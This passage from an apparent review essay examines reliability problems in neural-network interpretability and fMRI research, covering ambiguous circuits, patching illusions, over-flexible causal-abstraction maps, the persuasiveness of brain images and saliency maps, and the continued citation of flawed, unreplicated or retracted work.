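Trained networks can be just as ambiguous. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for every circuit in the network and found 85 that reproduced its output perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to label the neurons with logical operations such as AND and OR. They also started from two possible algorithms for XOR and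 found 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons, all with perfect scores under intervention.

The total of about 45,500 labelled circuits overstates the disagreement. In a second XOR network, for example, two explanations differ only in the final step, which is "not P" in one and "Q and not P" in the other. These give different answers only when P and Q are both 0, which never happens for any input to that network. Other explanations disagree more seriously, because they locate the same step in different neurons.

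The ambiguity grew with network size. The median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are very different from these toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why. In a larger network that they trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

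### Patching that switches on an unused pathway

Researchers often patch only one direction in the activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of units. With v as a vector of length 1 in that direction, the formula is:

patched activation = original + (p_source − p_original) × v

p_source and p_original measure how far the two activations extend along v. Makelov and colleagues used their toy network to show how this can mislead. If the original input is 1, the source input is 5, and v combines h₁ and h₂ equally, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

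The patch has changed the output exactly as replacing the input would, yet h₃, the unit that normally carries the signal, still holds 1. h₁ differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output. The patch transfers part of that difference to h₂, which is normally always 0 but affects the output when it changes. Makelov and colleagues call the route through h₂ a dormant pathway.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model passes along a signal about which name came first, and that one MLP layer contributes little to this signal. They searched that layer for a direction carrying the signal, using distributed alignment search. This method adjusts the direction by gradient descent until patching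 has the desired effect as often as possible (*Interpretability at Scale*, 2023).

| What they patched | Reduction in the right name's lead | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that can't affect the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

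The lead is the gap between the model's scores for the two names. Patching the direction in the MLP layer nearly halved the lead, but removing a part of the direction that does not affect the output by itself eliminated most of this effect. At least three quarters of the layer's 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the output by themselves, so a search for a direction can draw on many of them. The direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, kept much more of its effect in a similar test.

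Several developers of the search method replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They objected to the word "illusion" and regarded such results as facts about how networks represent information. They calculated that even h₃ in the toy network fails the test, because patching without the part that can't affect the output gives 1.8 instead of 5. But this calculation uses a shortened vector, while the patching formula requires one of length 1. With the correct length, the output is 5 for both h₃ and the supposedly illusory direction, so the test can't distinguish them in a network with only one output. The GPT-2 layer, which has 768 outputs, doesn't have this problem.

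Wu and colleagues also took the 4.2% to mean that the search had failed, since patching almost never changed the model's answer. They noted that the lead can halve without changing any answer, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that halves the lead still matters. A researcher who looked only at the lead might have reported this direction as a discovery, though it would have failed a test that required changed answers.

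In a second experiment, on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably objected that such a direction would probably not work for other facts. Testing a direction on the data used to fit it is circular analysis again, and it makes the experiment weaker evidence against proper use of the method.

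*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a method meant to avoid this problem. The method divides the activations into groups of directions that share as little information as possible, rather than choosing directions for their effect. It then patches these groups in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. In the toy network, the misleading direction shares a lot of information with the rest of the activations, so the method should not select it.

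### Maps that can fit any network

Causal abstraction compares a network with a complete algorithm. Researchers propose an algorithm and a map that links its variables to the network's activations. They change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the outputs agree. The share of cases where the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

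The result depends on how flexible the map is. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. They also fitted such maps to language models with random weights and reached 100% accuracy on the task with Mary and John, even though the models could not perform the task.

This is possible because random layers can preserve information about the input, which lets a flexible map perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. The map can recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and translate any change to that variable back into activations that produce the desired output.

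The proof doesn't invalidate most published studies, because they use linear maps, which are far less flexible. But the accuracy is meaningful only if the restriction to linear maps is justified, usually by the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions. Running the same search on random networks, as in the null test described earlier, would show how much of the accuracy comes from the map.

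### Is there one true explanation?

Realists think that a trained network carries out a particular algorithm and that interpretability researchers should try to find it. Many papers refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour, which seems to presuppose this view. Pragmatists think of an explanation as a simplified model and judge it by whether it helps people predict or control the network. They accept that different purposes may need different explanations.

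The realist position is more plausible for neural networks than for brains, because researchers can inspect and change every part of a network. In the two-pathway example, the right interventions ruled out all but one explanation. Realists still need to show that a practical set of interventions can do the same for the networks people use. They also need to decide which differences between explanations matter, since some, like the difference between the two versions of the final XOR step, never affect what the network does.

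There may be no unique answer even in principle. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity in their toy network, where rotating the axes of the hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. They consider this less of a problem in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix different components of the model.

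*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sides with the pragmatists, but argues that once researchers have chosen their questions, there is an objective answer to which explanation answers them best. Pragmatists therefore need to specify an explanation's intended use in advance, and show that it serves that use better than a simple baseline and better than an explanation the same method produces for an untrained network.

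An explanation that works for one purpose may fail for another. Someone who believes that the two-pathway network relies only on A can predict its output for every input. But if they disable A to stop the network from outputting 1, B will still produce that output.

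## Whether persuasive images mislead researchers

Many of the errors described so far reached readers as a bright map or a tidy diagram, and critics in both fields have blamed the pictures. Their complaint usually combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- People are more likely to believe a conclusion if an image accompanies it.
- Researchers choose analysis methods for the images they produce.
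- Journals, conferences and funders reward work with striking images.

### Brain images and belief

The popular claim that brain images are persuasive is based on experiments in *Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008). In the first, 156 students read three short invented news articles about brain imaging, one with a brain image, one with a bar chart and one with text only. The articles contained bad reasoning. One concluded that watching television improves mathematical ability, because watching television and doing arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Students rated from 1 to 4 whether the scientific reasoning made sense, and gave the highest ratings to articles with a brain image.

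In the second experiment, 128 students gave slightly higher ratings to articles with a brain image than to articles with a less familiar coloured map of brain activity. In the third, 108 students read a real BBC article, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals". Those who saw a brain image beside it agreed more strongly that brain imaging can work as a lie detector. The effects in the three experiments were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40 standard deviations, which are small to medium.

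This was weak evidence. The second result is significant at the 0.05 level only in a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.07. In the third experiment, the image raised agreement with the conclusion but had no effect on whether students thought the headline was a good summary. In the first experiment, the brain image gave readers slightly more reason than the bar chart to think the two tasks had something in common, because it showed where in the temporal lobe the activity was, while the chart gave only the total.

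Other researchers nevertheless cited McCabe and Castel's paper more than 200 times in about five years. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) collected examples of citations that exaggerated its findings. One paper in an education journal claimed that brain images make "both educators and scientists" more likely to believe a statement, although McCabe and Castel had tested only students.

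Michael and colleagues wanted to build on the finding but had trouble reproducing it. They then ran ten replications of the third experiment, which had shown the largest effect, with a total of 1,971 people. When they combined their results with the original data, a brain image raised agreement by only 0.07 points on the four-point scale (95% range 0.00 to 0.14), compared with the original estimate of 0.26.

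Two other teams got similar results. Hook and Farah (2013), in *Look Again*, gave 988 people articles illustrated with brain scans, photographs or bar charts, and the scans made no difference to how sound or convincing people found the research. Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013), in *Fooled By the Brain*, found no effect in four experiments. A fifth showed a bias, but only when people could compare brain images directly with other graphics. According to Medical Xpress (2014), Schweitzer had earlier looked for the bias in a courtroom setting, fully expecting to find it. When he didn't, he began to doubt the broader idea and went back to the original work.

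Irrelevant neuroscience seems to be more persuasive in words than in images. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues reported that adding such text made bad explanations of psychological findings more satisfying. Michael and colleagues repeated that experiment five times and confirmed the effect, at 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. They suggested that an image adds little once an article mentions the brain.

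*Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023) combined 60 experiments on text and images, with 13,088 participants in total. On average, neuroscience information raised ratings by 0.25 standard deviations, which means there is about a 57% chance that a randomly chosen reader who saw it would give a higher rating than one who didn't. Text had a stronger effect than brain images. The effect was also stronger on people's satisfaction and sense of understanding than on how convincing they found something or on mock jury verdicts.

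The average may be too high, because Bennett and McLaughlin found signs of publication bias. The results also varied so much that the true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.72. Some of the variation came from study design, with larger effects when the same people saw material both with and without neuroscience. That fits Schweitzer and colleagues' fifth experiment and McCabe and Castel's first two.

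A popular warning about misleading images was based on three small experiments, and the largest effect they found mostly disappeared when other researchers repeated the work. The warning probably spread because it was so plausible.

These studies are weaker evidence about scientists, since most participants in the replications were students or paid online volunteers. Expertise may not stop people from being misled. The Psychologist describes an experiment in which readers found articles about education most credible when they both mentioned neuroscience and showed a brain scan, and the effect was greater among people who knew more about neuroscience. A column in Scientific American, *The seductive allure of neuroscience and the science of persuasion*, argues that the question of whether brain images persuade is too crude, because their effect probably depends on how central the image is to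 the message and how carefully the audience is thinking.

### When the picture is the result

In most of these experiments, the image only illustrated a conclusion stated in the text. In interpretability, the image is often the main result. A saliency map or a set of images that activate a neuron may be the only evidence a reader gets, so a false sense of understanding could do more harm.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that persuasive images have misled researchers. A network's activations have far too many dimensions to imagine, so researchers turn them into images. A vivid image makes people feel that they understand the network, whether or not it represents the network faithfully, so they see less need to check.

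Their example of an intuition that fails in many dimensions is that most points in a bell curve lie near the middle. In one dimension, about 68% of values do lie within one standard deviation of the centre. But with 1,000 independent dimensions, the typical distance from the centre is about 32 standard deviations. Nearly all points lie between 29 and 34, so they form a thin shell, like a soap bubble, with almost none near the centre.

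The same mistake can affect pictures of what a neuron responds to. Some methods generate an "ideal" input by adjusting an image until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible. For a neuron that responds to random static, such a method may produce a plain grey square, because grey is the average value of every pixel. Someone who saw only the square could not tell that the neuron responds to static.

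Leavitt and Morcos think that neurons with an obvious meaning have a similar appeal. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues found a single neuron in a text network that tracked whether a review was positive. Donnelly and Roegiest later disabled this "sentiment neuron", and the network still detected sentiment almost as well. Leavitt and Morcos trained image networks in a way that discouraged neurons from responding to only one class of image. This generally did little harm to the networks' performance, and some performed better.

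These cases show that an appealing result can give the wrong impression of how a network works. Showing that this appeal led researchers to believe the results would require evidence about the researchers, which these cases don't provide.

### Whether saliency maps help people

If a saliency map explains a network, people who see the map should be better at predicting what the network will do. Leavitt and Morcos cite two tests of this. Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2017) found that saliency maps did not improve people's predictions of how a network would answer questions about pictures. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found only a weak improvement when people predicted how a network would classify new images.

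Results from a larger set of studies are more mixed. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that included a comparison without any explanation, 26 found a benefit on at least one measure or in one condition, 33 found no effect and 14 found that the maps made people perform worse. These numbers add up to more than 47 because many studies had several results. The counts don't show how large the effects were, and a small study can easily miss a real benefit. Only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance.

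Whether the maps helped depended on the task. If people had to judge the network, for example by predicting its answers or looking for biases, the maps usually helped only when the network was wrong. They usually helped people classify images with the network only when it was right. This may be because a map encourages people to accept the network's answer, an effect that several studies in the review reported. Müller also notes that a map shows where the important pixels are, but not what the network does with them.

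Newer studies have not settled the matter. In an experiment in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who already had another kind of explanation were right 75% of the time without saliency maps and 81.7% of the time with them. The sample was small, and the p-value was 0.09 even in a one-sided test. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) summarises the wider research on explanations and concludes that their effects vary, and that people's opinions of a system can even contradict how well they perform with it.

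*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) comes closer to testing whether a misleading image does harm. Participants learned to predict a classifier's answers with real explanations, with no explanations, or with maps that marked eye-catching parts of the image but contained no information about the classifier. The uninformative maps made people worse at predicting the answers than having no explanation did. This is better evidence of harm than any of the brain-image experiments provide, because the researchers knew the maps were uninformative and measured whether people made more mistakes.

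People's opinions of a map can't replace such a test. In *Visual explanations for polyp detection* (2022), most doctors preferred the method whose maps looked more intuitive. One liked it because the red part was mostly in the same place as the lesion. But a map that matches the doctor's own view isn't necessarily faithful to the network. If a network recognises wolves by the snow behind them, an unfaithful map that highlights the wolf will look more convincing than a faithful one that highlights the snow. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) add in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* that when a map looks wrong, we can't tell from its appearance whether the map or the network is at fault.

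Researchers still evaluate new methods by asking people for their opinions of the maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate whether maps gave enough information and made them trust the network's answer, then to choose the map that was easiest to understand. Their answers show which maps experienced people like, but not whether the maps helped them understand the network better.

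### How researchers choose a method

A method's popularity is poor evidence that people chose it for its pictures. Cluster tests in brain imaging colour whole regions, which look more impressive than a few scattered voxels. The picture suggests more than the test supports, because a significant cluster only shows that there is a real effect somewhere inside it. But cluster tests are also more sensitive, which could by itself explain their popularity. Saliency maps could likewise be popular because many of them are easy to compute.

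*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) directly asked 25 graduate students, postdoctoral researchers, data scientists and engineers which of two explanations they would rely on when the two disagreed, and why. Twenty of them had used explanation methods at work. The explanations were bar charts showing how much each of seven facts about a defendant had contributed to a network's prediction of whether the defendant had a high risk of reoffending.

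Participants cited the theory behind a method, or how recent it was, in 33% of cases. In 32%, they said one chart fitted their intuition better, and in 23%, they said they normally used a particular method for this kind of data. Of the 14 who had met such disagreements in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb, such as ease of use or good documentation. Five had no clear way to decide, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

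This is fair evidence that practitioners use their intuition to choose between explanations, although the sample was small and people may not choose the way they say they do. It isn't evidence that they prefer attractive pictures, because all the charts had the same design. A better test would give researchers the same results in plain and attractive forms and record which method they adopted.

Researchers rely on intuition to judge other interpretability methods as well as saliency maps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the internal workings of networks, concludes that researchers often validate these methods by intuitive plausibility instead of rigorous testing. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers also don't agree on what question a saliency map should answer. "Why is this a husky?" and "Why is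 this a husky and not a shih-tzu?" may need different maps, since features that all dogs share can help answer only the first. Without a specified question, researchers have little basis for judging a map except whether it looks reasonable.

### What publication rewards

Psychologists have long complained that brain images help researchers publish papers and win grants. Hook and Farah quote Paul Bloom, who wrote in 2006 that colleagues grumbled about needing "pretty color pictures of the brain" to publish in Science or Nature. Such complaints show what researchers believe about journals, but editors may have accepted papers with brain images for other reasons.

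Hook and Farah tested part of the claim about funding. In their first experiment, 180 people rated how much the research they read about deserved taxpayers' money. Descriptions with a brain scan averaged 54 out of 100, compared with 41 for those with a bar chart. In their largest experiment, with 614 people, the scores were almost identical, at 3.12 and 3.06 on a five-point scale. The early result was probably a fluke or specific to the first set of descriptions. The participants were members of the public, so these findings may not apply to grant panels, where experts choose between competing proposals on a limited budget.

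In interpretability, Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. To evaluate them, one in three papers relied only on anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that looked convincing. One in five included a study with users.

In a later survey, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure. Of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, 253 used terms such as "user evaluation" in their title or abstract. Suh and colleagues read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of all 18,254, had tested an explanation on people.

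The 0.7% is almost certainly too low, because a paper that described its user study only in the main text would not be among the 253. The total also includes papers that didn't introduce a method. Suh and colleagues argued that even if their search had missed nine in ten user studies, the true share would be only 7%. Nauta and colleagues' figure of 20% suggests the share can be higher still, at least among papers that introduce a method at a major conference.

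Researchers can also test a map's faithfulness without human participants, by changing the input or the network, and a paper that did so would still count towards the other 99.3%. Conversely, some of the 128 papers had weak tests. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and some researchers simply asked participants whether they thought a method was explainable.

The surveys show that researchers could publish explanation methods at leading conferences with only good-looking examples as evidence. They don't show whether the examples helped the papers get accepted, because neither survey compared accepted papers with rejected ones. Suppose a conference accepts 250 of 1,000 submissions, and about 83 of the accepted papers have only anecdotal evidence. If 333 of the submissions were of that kind, reviewers accepted a quarter of them, the same share as of the rest. If 500 were, reviewers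 accepted only 17% of them, compared with 33% of the rest, so anecdotal papers were at a disadvantage even though they made up a third of those accepted.

If papers with striking images were accepted more often, the images might not be the reason, since teams that make good figures may also have more time, money or experience. Press coverage is hard to interpret for the same reason, as is the popularity of the interactive articles that AI laboratories publish on their own websites. Those articles may attract readers because of their graphics, but also because the laboratory is famous or has access to models that others can't study. To separate these causes, researchers would have to show reviewers, journalists or readers versions of the same work that differ only in their images, as psychologists did with brain images.

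### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to keep using visualization. They call intuition essential for understanding, and would prefer an intuitive method to an unintuitive one if the two were otherwise equally good. They advise researchers to use a picture to form a hypothesis, then test the hypothesis another way, and to be more sceptical the more intuitive the picture feels.

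The wolf example comes from an experiment in which pictures helped. In 2016, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which all the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. They showed some of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw which parts of the photographs had influenced its answers, 3 trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow. Some of the change may have come from looking at the photographs twice, but the result fits Müller's finding that maps are most useful for judging a network when it makes mistakes.

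Researchers can easily test the students' suspicion without relying on the map, by adding snow behind a husky or removing it from behind a wolf and checking whether the classifier's output changes.

Leavitt and Morcos describe a similar step for neurons. Suppose a picture suggests that some neurons detect curves. If the network depends on these neurons, disabling them should make it worse at recognising round objects, and disabling the ones that respond most selectively to curves should have the largest effect. If the network instead represents curves across many neurons, removing the corresponding direction in the activations should do more damage than disabling the individual neurons. David Bau and colleagues (2019) ran this kind of test on networks that generate images. They identified groups of units that seemed to represent things such as windows or people, then changed the units' activations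 and checked whether those things appeared in or disappeared from the generated images.

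## Why corrected methods stay in use

After someone publishes a correction to a method, researchers may cite the affected papers less, cite the correction, or analyse their own data differently. Evidence about one change is not evidence about the others. For example, Woo, Krishnan and Wager (2014), in *Cluster-extent based thresholding in fMRI analyses*, advised researchers to use a cluster-defining threshold of 0.001 or stricter. By March 2026, Scopus listed 1,016 citations of their paper. Yet three years after it came out, most FSL users who ran cluster tests still used looser thresholds.

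### Citations of papers with a known error

In 2011, Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues reported that neuroscientists often wrongly conclude that two effects differ because one is significant and the other isn't. Suppose a treatment has an effect of 25 in one group and 10 in another, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so the difference could easily be chance. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues examined 157 papers from leading journals that needed to compare two effects in this way and found the error in 79. In about two thirds of those, it could have serious consequences for the results.

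Cor and Sood (2022), in *Significant Error*, checked whether people then cited the 79 papers with the error less, using the other 78 for comparison. Over the first year or two, the 79 papers gained about three citations a year relative to the others. Over three years, the estimated gain was 1.7 a year, with a 95% range from about 1 fewer to 4 more. Citations showed no sign of falling, and a large fall is unlikely. Results were similar for the papers with potentially serious errors.

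The early gain may have causes other than criticism attracting citations. The papers were only one or two years old in 2011, an age at which citations usually grow, and the more popular of two groups tends to gain more citations a year. Cor and Sood suggest another reason: to support an argument, other researchers often need a claim that an effect is larger in one condition than in another.

They also read a random sample of articles that cited the flawed papers. One of the 97 usable articles mentioned a problem. Some of the other 96 may have cited a part of the flawed paper that the error didn't affect. The critique was also about a habit found in many papers, so a reader would have had to check each cited paper for it.

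### Failed replications

A failed replication is easier to connect to a particular paper. In 2015, a large project published its attempts to repeat about a hundred psychology experiments from 2008. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (P. T. von Hippel, 2022) followed the citations of 98 of the original articles. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) combined papers from that project with others from economics and from the journals Nature and Science. *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (Coupé and Reed, 2021) studied only economics, and *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) studied only papers that had failed to replicate.

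| Study | Original papers | Compared with | Citations after a failed replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Hippel | 98 | Successful replications | 5–9% lower, not significant |
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | 80 | Successful replications | No significant change in the gap |
| Coupé and Reed | 204 | Similar papers without a replication | No penalty |
| Clark and colleagues | 228 | The same papers before the failure | 14% lower |

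*The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (2021) also found little change, but its 95 replications came from the same 2015 project that von Hippel used, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that papers that failed to replicate were cited about 16 more times a year than those that succeeded, both before and after the replication. Their explanation, which they acknowledge is a conjecture, is that reviewers may apply lower standards to interesting results, which then attract more citations. Experts who bet on the outcomes predicted fairly well which findings would fail, so reviewers probably had reason to doubt them too.

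Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12% of the later citations they read acknowledged the replication failure. Von Hippel found that under 3% of citing articles also cited the replication. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy counted any acknowledgement, including references to failures reported elsewhere, and von Hippel included citations of findings that had replicated successfully.

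### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of comparison. Suppose citations of older psychology papers fall by 10% after 2015 because the field has moved on, while citations of those that failed to replicate fall by 14%. A study that compares the failed papers with their own past will find a fall of 14%, while one that compares them with successful replications will find a fall of about 4%, because 86 is about 4% less than 90.

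Clark and colleagues accounted for the way citations normally rise and fall as a paper ages, but they could not rule out other causes, such as related experiments or changing standards. Still, comparing papers with their own past avoids a weakness of comparing findings that fail to replicate with those that succeed, since the two groups may differ in many ways that affect citations.

The length of the follow-up also matters. In Clark and colleagues' data, which ran to the end of 2022, the decline grew every year. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data ended in 2019. The replications of the Nature and Science papers came out in 2018, which left little more than a year of follow-up for those papers. A slowly growing effect would be hard to see in that time.

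Some of the studies were also small. Clark and colleagues calculated that reliably detecting the immediate drop takes about 100 papers with failed replications. Only 39% of the experiments in the 2015 project replicated, so von Hippel probably had around 60 failures. His nonsignificant result doesn't show that the effect is zero, and the true fall could be larger than 9%.

For psychology, a modest decline that builds up over several years seems to fit these results better than no effect or a prompt correction. The economics result fits less well, because about half of Coupé and Reed's replications, around 100, contradicted the original.

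Even the largest estimated decline leaves most citations in place. In Clark and colleagues' model, the average paper's citations fell from 24.1 a year to 20.8. If 12% of the remaining citations acknowledged the failure, as in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's sample, about 18.3 a year would still treat the finding as sound. That would be a drop of at most 24%, since some of the earlier citations may also have been critical.

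In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) read citations as well as counting them, to find out what people who keep citing a paper think of it. They chose four psychological effects that very large replications had contradicted. One was "ego depletion", the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. A classic experiment with 67 people had found a huge effect, but a replication with 2,141 people found almost none.

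Favourable citations of the original studies fell slightly, unfavourable ones rose slightly, and most citing articles did not mention the replication. Of the articles that cited the replication and still cited the original favourably, about half gave reasons for defending the original. Such a defence can be legitimate. The ego depletion replication, for instance, used a modified, computer-based version of the classic experiment. Some continued citation therefore reflects open disagreement, but much more of it shows no sign that the author knew about the replication.

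### Retractions and warnings

A retraction is a clearer signal than a failed replication because the journal withdraws the paper. In biomedicine, Furman and colleagues (2012) estimated that retraction reduced yearly citations by 65%, and Azoulay and colleagues (2015) estimated 69%. Both reductions are far larger than any estimate for failed replications.

Newer results are more mixed. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) compared retracted papers with similar ones still in good standing and found that the most cited papers lost the most citations, in number and generally as a proportion. But *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) found that retracted articles with many news mentions gained citations after retraction, while those with no mentions showed no significant change.

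Both results can be true. Suppose a popular paper goes from 20 citations a year to 25 after its retraction, while a similar, unretracted paper goes from 20 to 40. The retracted paper is cited more often than before, but 38% less than it might have been. Some of the new citations may come from editorials and other articles that discuss what went wrong.

A warning can also come too late to matter. The Scientist's *Integrity Concerns Fail to Slow Citation of Problematic Papers* describes a 2026 preprint by Hugo Studd and colleagues on 172 clinical trial papers by one nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23 of them and attached some other warning to 79. Citations rose and fell similarly with or without a warning, peaking about four to five years after publication. The warnings appeared after five years on average, when other articles and databases had already included the results. The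 papers came from 65 journals, so Studd and colleagues think their findings apply more widely, but another specialist, Jodi Schneider, is less convinced.

In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article and Future Citations*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre tested whether telling researchers that they had cited a retracted article would reduce later citations of it. Their randomized trial covered about 16,000 retracted articles. For half of the articles, they emailed researchers who had cited them, sending nearly 250,000 emails in early 2024. Of the 15,667 researchers who answered a survey question, 81% had not known about any of the retractions in question. Over a year of follow-up ending in May 2025, the articles in the notified half received new citations at almost the same rate as the others.

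This trial is better evidence about cause and effect than the other studies because the articles named in the emails were chosen at random. It confirms that many people don't know they are citing retracted work. But the emails went to people who had already cited the article, and many new citations probably come from others. DeVito and colleagues add that reference managers increasingly warn users about retractions, which may already have reduced citations in both halves of the trial.

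According to its March 2026 protocol, a new trial called *FLoRA-Notify* emails researchers whose preprints cite a study with a known replication, while they can still change the text. It then checks whether they cite the replication or stop citing the original. A larger citation study is also under way. Josefina Weinerova presented its preliminary results in May 2026, in a talk co-authored with Lukas Wallrich and Lukas Röseler, *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* The study uses a database of over 1,000 replications, with matched papers for comparison.

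### Citations of the correction

Critics can publish a correction in the same prestigious journal as the original paper and still get little attention. The American Economic Review prints critiques of its own papers as "comments". *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) found 56 comments from 2010 to 2020. They averaged seven citations a year, compared with 74 for the original papers over the same period. Even in three leading economics journals, including the Review itself, only 41 of 205 references to the original papers came with a reference to the comment.

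Some comments don't deserve a citation because they confirm the original or criticise only a minor part of it. Ankel-Peters and colleagues therefore rated each comment's importance and surveyed the researchers on both sides. The pattern was similar for the comments that seemed most important. They also saw no fall in citations of the original papers, although they judged this from graphs, without a formal test. Another obstacle is that the critics and original authors surveyed often disagreed about whether the paper's contribution still stood.

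A critique of a method can be cited much more often than a comment on one economics paper, because it is useful to far more people. Woo and colleagues' paper has 1,016 citations, and anyone who runs a cluster test can cite it to support a choice of threshold. But the citation count doesn't show how many of the people who cited the paper followed its advice.

### Software defaults

Woo and colleagues surveyed 814 fMRI studies published in seven leading journals in 2010 and 2011. Of these, 607 used cluster tests, and 484 of those gave enough detail to work out the cluster-defining threshold. The factor most closely related to the threshold was the software's default setting, which was 0.001 in SPM and 0.01 in FSL. When a paper used several thresholds, Woo and colleagues recorded the strictest, so they probably undercounted loose thresholds somewhat.

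A survey can't prove that the default caused the choice. For example, laboratories that worry most about false positives may prefer SPM. But it's unlikely that users of each package independently settled on its default value.

Andy Yeung repeated the survey with 388 papers from 2017 in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*. Among studies that used cluster tests, 70.9% of those using SPM set the recommended threshold of 0.001 or a stricter one, compared with 37.6% for AFNI and 23.1% for FSL. In Woo and colleagues' earlier survey, about 20% of FSL studies had done so.

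The FSL comparison includes few studies, at most 69 in the earlier survey and 79 in the later one, so the change of about three percentage points has a margin of error of at least 13 points. FSL users clearly hadn't switched to 0.001 in large numbers, but a modest improvement is possible.

The survey is a limited test of whether *Cluster failure* changed practice, because Yeung collected the papers in July 2017, only about a year after *Cluster failure* came out. Many of the researchers must have finished their analyses before they could have read it. The survey is a fairer test of Woo and colleagues' advice, which had been available for more than three years. Only 6 of the 270 studies with cluster tests used a permutation test, one of the remedies.

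Researchers might also keep a loose threshold because it produces larger clusters that look more convincing, which Woo and colleagues thought would be tempting in small studies. If that were the main reason, small studies should use looser thresholds than large ones, but Yeung found almost no relationship between sample size and threshold. A few studies used unusual values such as 0.0125, which he thought could make it look as if researchers had adjusted the threshold to get the clusters they wanted. For most studies, habit and the default seem a better explanation.

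Other practices may have changed more. In Yeung's survey, only 4.4% of papers reported results without any correction for multiple comparisons, whereas Joshua Carp had found 41% in papers from 2007 to 2012. Much of that gap may come from which papers each of them sampled, because Woo and colleagues found only 6% in papers from 2010 and 2011.

### Citing a paper as permission

Some researchers justify a lenient threshold by citing the 2009 article in which Lieberman and Cunningham proposed p < 0.005 in a group of at least ten voxels. In principle, a reader can check whether the article supports the threshold. Yeung (2024), in *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)*, did this for 225 research articles published between 2019 and 2022. In 152 of them, researchers cited the 2009 article to justify their threshold:

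| Threshold they used | Papers |
|---|---|
| One that the 2009 article recommended (p < 0.005 with 10 or 20 voxels) | 30 |
| An established correction for multiple comparisons | 44 |
| Another uncorrected p-value, usually with a minimum cluster size | 78 |

The 44 papers in the middle row already used corrected thresholds, so they didn't need the article to justify them. Of the 78 in the last row, 51 gave no reason for departing from the recommended values. Seven described their threshold as stricter, and five said that earlier studies had used it. A threshold justified by earlier use can survive without anyone checking it again, because each new paper becomes another precedent.

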